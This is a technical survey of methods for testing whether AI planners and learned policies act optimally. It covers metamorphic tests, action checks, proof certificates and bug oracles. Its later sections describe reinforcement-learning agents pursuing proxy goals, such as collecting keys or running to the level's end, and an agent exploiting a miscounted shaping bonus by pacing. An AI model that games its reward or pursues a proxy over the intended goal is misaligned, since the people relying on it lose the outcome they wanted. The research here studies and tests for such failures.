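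In metamorphic testing, the tester changes a problem so that the correct answers to the old and new versions must stand in a known relation, and then checks whether the program's answers do. For planning, a useful relation starts from an action a that leads from state s to state s′. Taking a and then following the best plan from s′ is one way to reach the goal from s, so

h\*(s) ≤ cost(a) + h\*(s′),

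where h\* is again the true cost of the cheapest remaining plan. The tester runs the planner from both states. If its plan from s costs more than cost(a) plus the cost of its plan from s′, the plan from s is suboptimal.

In the graph from the previous section, the route from S through A costs 1 + 3 and the route through B costs 2 + 4. With the overestimate h(A) = 7, the planner returns the route through B, which costs 6. If the tester starts the same planner at A, it returns the only route from there, which costs 3. Going from S to A and then following that plan costs 4, so the plan of cost 6 was suboptimal. This would be proven even if the plan from A were not the best one, because a validator can confirm that the joined plan works and what it costs. The joined plan can also serve as the reference in the two-plan test.

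Starting at B would have revealed nothing, since 2 + 4 equals the 6 that the planner had already returned. The choice of follow-up problem therefore matters. In *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) present MorphinPlan, a framework for making this choice. They note that earlier work tested whether planners return valid plans and find a plan when one exists, but largely neglected optimality. MorphinPlan generates follow-up problems from an initial problem and uses mutation testing to select them, focusing on the states most likely to reveal a suboptimal plan. In mutation testing, a tester plants small errors in a program and sees which tests expose them. A test that exposes many planted errors is a reasonable choice for finding an unknown one.

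The small graph is enough to show how to use planted errors to tell useful follow-up problems from useless ones. The table below uses three faults from the previous section: the overestimate h(A) = 7, a search that ranks states by h alone, and a search that stops as soon as it generates the goal. The last two use h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1, which are not overestimates. Each fault alone makes the planner return the route of cost 6 from S.

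| Follow-up problem | Relation that must hold | Overestimate | Ranking by h alone | Stopping too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at A | Cost from S ≤ 1 + cost from A | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Start at B | Cost from S ≤ 2 + cost from B | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Remove the step from S to B | Cost does not fall | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Multiply action costs by 10, leave h alone | Cost rises exactly tenfold | Exposed | Missed | Exposed |
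| Multiply action costs and h by 10 | Cost rises exactly tenfold | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row is the realistic case of the scaling test, because most planning heuristics compute their estimates from the action costs. With such a heuristic, the planner makes the same mistake on both versions of the problem, so its answers agree.

A planner is optimal if it returns the empty plan at every goal state and satisfies the one-step relation for every action in every state it could reach. The proof works backwards along an optimal plan. At the goal, the planner's cost of 0 is correct. At the state before, the relation limits the planner's cost to that of the last action, which is the optimum there, and the same argument applies to each earlier state. But a problem with n facts can have up to 2^n states, so in practice a tester checks only a sample, and passing gives some confidence that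 the planner is optimal but doesn't prove it.

A violation is also not a fault if the planner isn't guaranteed to find optimal plans. For weighted A*, the tester should multiply the right side of the relation by the weight.

*MET-MAPF* applies the method to programs that route several agents at once. It presents ten relations, because checking only that the agents arrive without colliding would miss needlessly long paths. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* tests learned policies in a similar way, by comparing a policy's results on pairs of states where one is known to be easier than the other.

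### Finding the first bad decision in a plan

A plan of 50 actions may be suboptimal because of a single one. Eisenhut and colleagues define an action a as optimal in a state s if at least one optimal plan from s begins with it. If a leads to s′, this is true exactly when

h\*(s) = cost(a) + h\*(s′).

Otherwise the right side is larger, and the difference is the extra cost that the action causes. Adding up these differences along a plan gives the plan's total excess over the optimum. The following plan costs 15, and the optimum is 10:

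| Step | h\* before the step | Cost of the action | h\* after the step | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The first bad decision is step 2, which moves the plan further from the goal. Step 3 is the right action in the state that step 2 led to, even if no optimal plan from the start passes through that state. Step 4 is a separate mistake. Eisenhut and colleagues propose finding such mistakes by checking each action in the output of a supposedly optimal planner. Their experiments, however, tested randomly chosen actions, not the output of faulty planners.

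The obvious method runs A* twice, once from s and once from s′, and compares the two costs. Often one of the searches can stop early or is unnecessary:

- If the search from s returns a plan that begins with a, the action is optimal.
- If the search from s′ finds that the goal is out of reach, the action is not optimal.
- If some known plan from s costs less than cost(a) plus a proven lower bound on the cost from s′, the action is not optimal.

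The third rule can use any plan from s, even a suboptimal one. A fast planner such as LAMA can supply this plan while the search from s′ raises the lower bound. A better plan found during metamorphic testing would also work.

Eisenhut and colleagues' main contribution is AOCA*, which determines with a single search whether a is optimal. The search begins with both s and s′ on the open list and a tag on s′. A tag means that the cheapest path found so far to a state begins with a. Each new state inherits the tag, or the lack of one, from the state that generated it. If the search finds a cheaper path to a state, it updates the tag to match that path, and if two paths cost the same, it keeps the tag. When f-values tie, it removes tagged states from the open list first. The first goal state removed therefore has a tag if and only if a is optimal.

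The tester only needs to know whether the action is optimal, so the search can often stop sooner. If every state on the open list has a tag, all later states will too, so the action is optimal. If no state on the list has a tag, the action is not optimal. Both rules require knowing that the goal is reachable from s.

In the small graph, suppose the tester checks whether going from S to B is optimal, using a heuristic of zero everywhere. The open list starts with S and a tagged B at cost 2. AOCA* expands S and adds A at cost 1, then expands A and adds G at cost 4, both untagged. It expands B next, but the path to G through B costs 6, so G keeps its cheaper path and stays untagged. Only G is now on the list, so the search stops and reports that the action is not optimal.

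AOCA* needs an admissible heuristic, so the tester needs to check that any heuristic taken from the planner being tested is admissible. With h(A) = 7 and h(B) = 3, for example, AOCA* would leave A on the list, remove the goal it reached through B, and wrongly report that going to B was optimal.

In theory the check is as hard as planning. Eisenhut and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Their proof adds a new initial state with two actions to an arbitrary planning problem. The first action has zero cost and leads to the original initial state. The second leads straight to the goal but has a higher cost than any plan the original problem could need. The zero-cost action is optimal exactly when the original problem has a plan, so an efficient way to check actions would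 also efficiently determine whether a plan exists. The second action guarantees that the new problem has a solution, so the check is no easier when the goal is known to be reachable.

They tested the methods on 1,589 problems from the planning competitions of 1998 to 2023, choosing two actions at random in each problem's initial state, which gave 3,178 questions. The table shows how many questions each method answered within 30 minutes, using three standard admissible heuristics.

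| Method | LM-cut | Cartesian abstractions | Merge-and-shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A* searches, one after the other | 1,507 | 1,559 | 1,541 |
| The same, stopping early by comparing bounds | 1,535 | 1,576 | 1,556 |
| Two A* searches in parallel, with early stopping | 1,594 | 1,634 | 1,602 |
| The same, with LAMA also running | 1,602 | 1,643 | 1,622 |
| AOCA* | 1,640 | 1,648 | 1,616 |

AOCA* came first with two of the three heuristics, even though the parallel methods had two or three times the computing resources. Its advantage over the parallel searches was clearest when the action was optimal. When the action was suboptimal, a low-cost plan from LAMA could often settle the question just as fast. In Termes, a set of problems about robots that build structures from blocks, AOCA* with LM-cut resolved all 40 questions, while the two separate searches resolved 8.

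Eisenhut and colleagues also compared AOCA* with an ordinary A* search from the same state, and found that checking an action is no harder in practice than finding an optimal plan, and can be far easier. With LM-cut, AOCA* answered 106 questions in under a tenth of a second each where A* took at least a minute or failed. But even the best result in the table left 48 percent of the questions unanswered. The questions were about initial states, and states near the end of a plan should usually be easier, so a tester with a long plan may get answers only for its later part, and may find a bad decision there without being able to show that it was the first.

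When full optimal searches are feasible, a tester can find a plan's first bad decision by binary search instead of checking every action. The cost so far plus h\* never falls along a plan, and it first exceeds the optimal cost right after that decision. In the four-step plan above, the sum is 10 at the start and 10, 14, 14 and 15 after the four actions. Once the optimal cost is known, this method takes six optimal searches for a suboptimal plan of 64 actions.

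### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

A planner can also provide evidence for its own answer if it is a certifying algorithm, which outputs a proof along with its result for a separate program to check. Such proofs are newer in planning than in some related fields. *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) reports that the main competition for solvers of logical formulas has required them since 2013, and the main one for hardware verification since 2024.

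A simple way to prove that a plan is optimal is to add a cost counter to the problem, forbid plans that cost at least as much as the one returned, and have a planner prove that the new problem has no solution. Mugdan and colleagues show why this can become impractical. Suppose a room has n lights, each with its own switch, and the goal is to turn them all on. A* with the LM-cut heuristic finds the best plan after expanding n states. To prove that no plan has fewer than n actions, the same search on the modified problem has to expand 2^n − 1 − n states, which is 1,048,555 for 20 lights. This approach doesn't use the reasoning already done in the original search.

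Their second approach keeps that reasoning by deriving lower bounds for sets of states. Suppose a state has only two actions, costing 6 and 4, and reaching the goal after them costs at least 2 and 5 respectively. Then reaching the goal from that state costs at least min(6 + 2, 4 + 5) = 8. In their experiments, checking these proofs took extra time but was feasible, and all of them passed. It isn't clear how to use this system efficiently with heuristics that work backwards from the goal.

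Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, aim for a more general format. Let C be the cost of the returned plan. The planner describes a set of pairs, each made up of a state and a cost at which a plan might reach it. It then proves three things:

- The set contains the initial state at cost 0.
- Any action that starts from a pair in the set and keeps the total cost below C leads to another pair in the set.
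- The set contains no goal state at a cost below C.

So no plan costs less than C. A lower-cost plan would start inside the set and could never leave it, but would have to end at a goal state outside the set.

A* builds the set as it runs. Each time it removes a state from the open list, it logs the state and the cost of reaching it, and the set includes that state at that cost or any higher one. For each state n still on the list at the end, the heuristic must supply a proof of its estimate h(n). The proof must show that a plan that reaches n at a cost of C − h(n) or more can't reach the goal for a total of less than C. C isn't known until A* finds a plan, so A* writes placeholders in the log and fills them in when it stops.

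In the small graph with h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 3, A* returns the route through A, so C is 4. The log includes S at cost 0 or more and A at cost 1 or more. B is still on the open list, and the heuristic has to cover it from cost 4 − 3 = 1 upwards, which it does correctly because the step from B to G costs 4. From S at cost 0, the two possible steps lead to A at cost 1 and B at cost 2, and both pairs are in the set. Neither leads to the goal at a total cost below 4, which completes the proof.

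The proof that a heuristic's values are lower bounds depends on how the heuristic computes them. A pattern database ignores all but a few facts of the problem, computes the exact remaining cost for every state of this simplified problem, and stores the results in a table. Every real plan also solves the simplified problem at the same cost, so the stored numbers never overestimate the real remaining cost. The core of the proof is that no action lowers the stored number by more than the action's cost. The planner proves this once for each simplified state and action, then reuses the result for all the states it evaluates.

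The other heuristic that Dold and colleagues cover, h^max, assumes that facts, once true, stay true and that making several facts true costs only as much as the most expensive of them. The heuristic needs a new proof for each state it evaluates.

The proofs consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that can be only 0 or 1. There is one variable for each fact and one for each binary digit of the cost. For example, 4c₂ + 2c₁ + c₀ ≥ 3 means that the cost is at least 3. These constraints make it easy to combine logic and arithmetic in one proof, which an existing checker, VeriPB, can process.

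A plan validator first confirms that the plan reaches the goal and computes its cost. A separate verifier then confirms that the constraints describe the original problem and uses VeriPB to check the three proofs. The verifier doesn't assume that A* is correct or that the heuristic is admissible, so an error in either cannot make it accept a false claim.

The remaining risk is an error in the method or in the checking programs. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* (2026) addresses the method with a proof in Isabelle, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof shows that a valid certificate guarantees the lower bound and that a completed A* run with either heuristic yields a valid certificate. AI models wrote most of the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash formalized the guarantee with guidance from the human author, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little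 interaction.

Dold and colleagues argue that logging proofs slows A* by at most a constant factor, but they give no running times. The best available measurements come from programs that log VeriPB proofs for other optimization problems. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) studied a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical constraints as possible. The median slowdown from logging was 19 percent, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. Checking the proofs was too slow for practical use.

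In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), the median slowdown from proof logging was 10.7 percent, and checking typically took almost six times as long as solving. Of the 741 problems solved with logging, 712 had proofs that VeriPB could check within ten hours. The proofs also exposed nine cases in which Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimizer, had wrongly claimed that a solution was optimal, and four wrong results from an exact version of the solver SCIP. Planning may differ, but these figures suggest that writing a proof usually adds little time and that checking it is the bottleneck.

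### Choosing a procedure, and when to blame the heuristic

| Procedure | What it can prove | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | That a plan is suboptimal, by producing a cheaper one | Mistakes that affect both problems alike | One more planner run per follow-up problem |
| Action optimality checking | Whether a given action begins an optimal plan | Anything beyond its time or memory limit | About one optimal search per action, often less |
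| Optimality certificate | That no cheaper plan exists | A cheaper plan, which a failed check does not supply | Changes to the planner, slower search, and possibly much slower checking |

Metamorphic testing is a sensible place to start, because it needs only the planner's inputs and outputs, and any violation proves that the planner returned a suboptimal plan. Without a second optimal search, only the certificate can prove that the plan for a particular problem is optimal, but it requires access to the planner's code and a proof method for its heuristic.

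All three procedures take the stated action costs as given. If someone has entered the cost of the step from A to G as 6 instead of 3, the route through B is the cheapest under those costs. Metamorphic tests will find no violation, both steps will count as optimal, and the certificate will pass. The procedures can therefore reveal when a search fails to optimize its objective, but not when the objective is wrong. The one exception is when the problem file has the right cost and the planner misreads it. The certificate will then fail, because the verifier works from the original file.

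A suboptimal plan doesn't show that the heuristic caused the problem. In the small graph, the overestimate, the ranking by h alone and the early stop all produce the same plan of cost 6. For all three, action optimality checking identifies the move from S to B as a mistake that added 2 to the cost.

Replacing the heuristic with zero can also mislead. The program that stops too early would then expand A before B, generate the goal at cost 4 and return the optimal plan. The heuristic would seem to be at fault, although the error was in the goal test. A better check is to look for overestimates along the cheaper plan, correct only those values and run the planner again. If it returns the cheaper plan, the overestimates caused the error.

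A failed certificate can narrow down the cause more directly, because the heuristic and the search contribute separate parts of the proof. With h(A) = 7 and a returned plan of cost 6, the heuristic's part would have to show that getting from A to the goal costs at least 6. It fails because the step from A to G costs 3.

In the program that stops too early, h(A) is 3, so the heuristic only has to cover A at costs of 6 − 3 = 3 or more, and it can. But the step from S reaches A at a cost of 1. The search's part of the proof fails because the search never expanded A, so the set doesn't include that pair. The code that writes the proof can also contain errors, so the engineer should confirm that a cheaper plan exists before repairing either part.

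## Testing a learned policy from outside, and what behaviour leaves undecided

A learned policy is harder to examine than a hand-written planner because it maps each state to an action, with no open list to inspect and no separate heuristic to call. A tester can still start the policy in any state of a simulator, let it run, and ask whether it could have done better from that state.

### What counts as a policy bug

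Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, define a bug as a state from which some other policy does better than the one being tested. The tester chooses a testing objective, which gives a value V^π(s) to running policy π from state s. V\*(s) is the best value any policy can achieve from s. The state is a bug if V^π(s) and V\*(s) differ, and the size of the difference measures how serious the bug is. Earlier work mostly looked for situations in which the policy fails, but under this definition a failure that no policy could have avoided is not a bug.

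They use two testing objectives. The first is plan cost, which is infinite if the policy never reaches the goal. The second is whether the policy reaches the goal wherever that is possible, regardless of cost. The testing objective can differ from the training objective, so whether a behaviour counts as a bug depends on the objective the tester chose. For example, someone who trained a driving policy to minimize travel time can still test whether it avoids every avoidable crash.

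A state can be a bug even if the policy's first action there is right, because the mistake may come later. Checking each action separately, as action optimality checking does, can miss a fault when there are zero-cost actions. Suppose each of two states has two zero-cost actions, one leading to the goal and one leading to the other state. Moving to the other state begins an optimal plan, so it passes the check. But a policy that makes this move in both states goes back and forth forever.

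### Confirming a bug without knowing the best plan

Deciding whether a state is a bug is at least as hard as optimal planning, and people usually train policies for problems where optimal planning is too slow. Testers therefore use oracles that confirm only some of the bugs.

The many admissible heuristics developed for planning can't prove that a state is a bug, because they give only lower bounds on the optimal cost. Suppose the policy's plan costs 15. If a heuristic gives 8, the optimal cost could be anything from 8 to 15, so the state may or may not be a bug. If it gives 15, the plan is optimal and the state is not a bug. A known plan of cost 12 would prove that the state is a bug.

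Comparing two states looks more promising. Suppose the policy's plan costs 8 from state s₀ and 18 from state s. Bounds put the optimal cost between 6 and 8 at s₀ and between 9 and 12 at s. From s₀ to s, the optimal cost rises by at most 12 − 6 = 6, while the policy's cost rises by 10, so s must be a bug. But the upper bound of 12 already proved this, because it is below 18. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that this always happens. Write c for the policy's cost, L for the lower bound and U for the upper bound. The comparison works only if

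c(s) − c(s₀) > U(s) − L(s₀), which is the same as c(s) − U(s) > c(s₀) − L(s₀).

The right-hand side of the second inequality can't be negative, so U(s) is below c(s). Confirming a bug from such bounds therefore always requires having a better plan.

They tried several oracles, or methods of detecting bugs, on ASNets, neural networks that learn one policy for a whole planning domain, in ten domains. One oracle used Aras, a program that tries to improve a given plan. Another tried every sequence of up to two actions and ran the policy from each resulting state. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy reached the goal from every test state, but Aras found a better plan from 90 percent of them and the two-action search from 15 percent. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, the two-action search found a better plan from 49 percent of test states and Aras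 from 20 percent. The oracles found no bugs in Spanner. A policy that always reaches the goal can therefore be suboptimal from almost every state, and a low bug count from one oracle is weak evidence against this.

### Oracles that compare easier and harder states

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) avoids the search for a better plan by applying a metamorphic relation to pairs of states. The method changes a state s into a state t that is certainly no harder, for example by removing an obstacle. If the policy fails more often from t than from s, it has a bug at t, because a lower failure rate is possible there. The lowest possible rate from t is no higher than the lowest possible from s, which is no higher than the policy's own rate from s.

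They tested policies for three simulated tasks:

- In Highway, a car drives along a two-lane road, and removing a car ahead of it makes the task easier.
- In LunarLander, a spacecraft lands on uneven ground, and lowering the ground gives it more time.
- In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain, and smoothing the terrain helps it.

Highway was small enough that the true answer could be computed for every test state. The oracle found an average of 553.2 of the 588.7 bugs, or 94 percent. Counting every failure as a bug would have been much less accurate. In LunarLander, at least half of the failures checked were unavoidable.

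To save time, they also compared single runs with the same random seed, which fixes how the environment behaves. This can wrongly count a decision as a fault, because a decision that leads to a crash with one seed may still be the best choice on average, and the policy has no information about the seed. In LunarLander, however, 98 percent of the faults found this way were real bugs. The changes from s to t also have to be small, because if t is much easier than s, the policy will probably succeed from t and the test will find nothing.

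Eniser and colleagues designed these changes by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* describes how to derive them from the planning problem itself. A program computes a dominance function D(s, t), which never exceeds h\*(s) − h\*(t), where h\* is the optimal remaining cost. If D(s, t) = 2, the goal is at least 2 cheaper to reach from t than from s. A policy whose plans cost 10 from s and 9 from t then has a bug at t, because a plan costing at most 8 exists there. If D(s, t) = −2, the goal costs at most 2 more to reach from t than from s, so plans costing 10 from s and 13 from t also prove a bug at t.

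The simplest version compares each test state with up to ten altered copies. A better version stores the lowest known cost for every state it has seen and uses D to pass each improvement on to other states. A short search or a separate planner can supply further improvements. The table shows the percentage of test states that each oracle confirmed as bugs.

| Domain | Altered copies | Shared bounds with a short search | Aras and a planner | Shared bounds, Aras and a planner |
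|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 23.2 | 32.6 | 32.6 |

The shared bounds add little to the final count in most of these domains, but they usually find bugs sooner. In Satellite, they also find some that the other methods miss.

The choice of test states also affects how often testing finds bugs. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, steer random walks towards states where the policy's path looks wasteful. One of their measures subtracts the estimated cost of the cheapest path between two states from the cost of the policy's path. In a problem about unloading aircraft parts, this raised the share of test states confirmed as bugs from 35.9 to 51.8 percent. In Gripper, they confirmed no bugs using a new implementation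 of ASNets, so the high rate in the 2022 study was a property of that trained policy and need not hold for ASNets in general.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) presents the newest oracle, which compares a policy with others saved during its own training. If any of them does better from a state, that state is a bug. The oracle can also switch between policies partway through a plan, so even a policy that never reaches the goal may contribute a better section. It performed about as well as the best existing oracles, and combining it with them worked best.

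### Agents that can't see the whole problem

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, applied the idea to agents that look for objects in simulated homes using a camera. They made four kinds of change, none of which should shorten an optimal route:

- sending the agent towards a different object for the first quarter of the run
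- replacing one action halfway through
- narrowing the camera's field of view
- changing materials or lighting

In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet but 113 when it had to pass through an intermediate goal first. Across four models, adding an intermediate goal reduced the number of steps in 31.9 percent of cases on average.

A shorter run proves that a shorter route existed, but not that the agent made a bad decision, because the agent didn't know where the object was. In another case, an agent found a bed in 44 steps under dim light and 149 under bright light. Wu and colleagues explain that the bed stood out better in the dim room, so the agent noticed it on entering. They also attribute some of the gains from detours to what the agent happened to see on the way. This is the same problem as judging a policy by one random seed. If a change merely altered the route at random,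 the second run would be shorter about half the time, so we can infer little about how poor the decisions were from the 31.9 percent rate alone.

Averaging over many homes would make the test fairer. An agent with a wide view can always ignore the edges of the picture, so if it searches well, it should need no more steps on average than it would with a narrow view. If it needs more, it is making poor use of what it sees.

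### Why a bug doesn't identify its cause

Suppose a Sokoban policy solves a level in 40 steps when 30 would do, and an oracle confirms the bug. The policy might prefer short solutions but have missed the 30-step one. Or it might have considered both solutions and been indifferent to their length. The behaviour and the oracle's result are the same in both cases.

The two-plan test can't distinguish a search fault from a wrong objective from outside, because it requires scoring both plans with the planner's own objective and the tester has only the reward. The 30-step solution has the higher reward by definition, since that is why the longer one counts as a bug. The tester would therefore always attribute the longer solution to the search, even if the policy was indifferent to length.

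The alternative is to infer the policy's objective from its choices across many levels. To know when this can work, we need to know which differences between objectives can affect behaviour.

### Rewards that change nothing

Designers often add extra rewards to help a policy learn, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

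F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. The sum telescopes to

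γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of a run that never ends if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because the first term shrinks to zero. Every run from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the runs keep their order. Likewise, the value of each action in state s changes by −Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

An agent is in a corridor, three steps from a goal worth 10. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, and there is a limit of 100 steps and no discounting. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the agent gains 1 for each step nearer and loses 1 for each step away. If the designer keeps the bonus for stepping nearer but forgets the penalty for stepping away, a step away loses only 0.1 and the step back gains 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so pacing away and back gains 0.8 per cycle.

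| Behaviour | No extra reward | Potential-based reward | Bonus without a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal (3 steps) | 9.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Pace 48 times, then walk to the goal (99 steps) | 0.1 | 3.1 | 51.1 |

The potential-based reward adds 3 to both rows, so their difference stays at 9.6. With the uncharged bonus, pacing is far better. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other change is guaranteed to be safe except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant.

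The Sokoban reward is close to the safe form. Its +1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off equal the changes in a potential, the number of boxes on targets. Without discounting, these terms add 4 to the return of every solution to a level that starts with all four boxes off their targets, so they can't affect which solution is best. They do affect how failed attempts rank, because the potential may not be zero when time runs out. An attempt that ends with three boxes on targets earns 3 from these terms, while one that ends with none earns 0.

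The same cancellation occurs in A* if we replace the cost of each action a from s to s′ with cost(a) + h(s′) − h(s). Along a path from the start to n, the new costs add up to g(n) + h(n) − h(start), which is f(n) minus a constant, so A* searches in order of these modified costs. Since h is zero at the goal, a finished plan's modified cost is its real cost minus the same constant. The heuristic therefore changes the order of the search but not which finished plan is cheapest.

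This also explains the faulty search in which h(A) was 7 and the step from A to the goal cost 3. That step has a modified cost of 3 + 0 − 7 = −4. The route through A has a high modified cost until its last step lowers the total by 4, and A* stops before taking that step.

### What behaviour can and can't reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. A perfect planner's behaviour therefore can't reveal a potential-based addition to its objective. For example, one planner might maximize the Sokoban reward while another maximizes that reward plus a potential-based term. If both always find the best plan, they choose equally good plans on every level, so testing them on new arrangements of walls or boxes can't tell them apart.

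An imperfect planner's behaviour can reveal the addition. If the planner looks only one step ahead, it picks the action with the highest value of r + γΦ(s′), where r is the immediate reward. The potential then works like a heuristic in a greedy search, and a misleading potential causes mistakes that disappear if the planner looks far enough ahead.

Other differences are hidden only because the tester has not yet seen a situation that reveals them. Both rewards in the corridor favour stepping towards the goal, but they score pacing differently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) borrows a distinction from earlier work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Representational unidentifiability comes from changes to a reward, such as rescaling, that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards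 favour the same behaviour in the situations observed but not in all others. Further tests can reduce only the second kind.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce a capable agent with the wrong objective if the right and wrong objectives lead to different behaviour only outside the training environments. This generalises the point that Hubinger and colleagues made with the button and the lamp. A tester should therefore look for cases where something useful in training stops being useful, because a policy that pursues a heuristic for its own sake will keep following it there.

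### Experiments that break the link

In the Keys and Chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward.

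The best-known experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

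The researchers also tested what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. Its training method produces both a policy and a value function, called the critic. The critic gave the highest values to states near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the policy had been following the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall. Instead, it went through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate peaked just before it. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. A value estimate that comes with a policy is therefore not reliable evidence of what the policy pursues.

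These failures are examples of goal misgeneralization. In capability misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent stops acting competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization by following the bot while collecting penalties. When they flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of capability.

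Another of their experiments shows how an agent can keep following a rule after it stops being useful. The agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 when a monster caught it. Shields gave no reward, but each could destroy one monster. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which sometimes included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

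Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that compares how well two explanations predict the agent's path: that it was pursuing some reward, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing some reward, and 0.07 for an agent that had lost its way. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization never specifies how low the reward must be.

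### What recent work has added

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how the choice of training levels affects goal misgeneralization. If the proxy and the goal conflict in only 1 percent of levels, a policy that follows the proxy loses little average reward. Minimax regret training minimizes the worst shortfall from the best achievable result, so those rare levels matter a great deal. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, although they didn't always find the minimax regret policy.

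Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history shapes what it pursues. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. From these results they calculated a score for each object, separately for each agent, and used the scores to predict the agent's choices between pairs left out of the calculation. They correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of cases, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even between objects they had never seen in training.

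Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. A tester who considers only proxies for the latest reward may therefore overlook one left over from earlier training. The scores measure what an agent chooses but don't explain why, so a high score for crosses might mean that the network values them or just that it detects them easily.

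Readable policies can suggest what to test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The tree showed that the policy had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but by Shah and colleagues' standard, getting stuck is a capability failure unless the agent can be shown to be heading for a particular place.

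### Designing a test

These experiments suggest the following procedure for testing whether a policy is pursuing a heuristic for its own sake.

1. Write down the intended objective and the suspected heuristic precisely enough to score a run by each. If they differ only by a potential-based term, they have the same best plans, and a test of what the policy pursues can't separate them.
2. Find out why following the heuristic paid off in training. In Keys and Chests, it was because keys were scarce.
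3. Build levels where that reason no longer holds and the two objectives favour different actions. Change as little else as possible, and include matching levels where they still agree.
4. Check that the policy can still do what the intended objective requires. Otherwise a failure may only show a lack of skill.
5. Before running the test, decide what each explanation predicts, including plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident.
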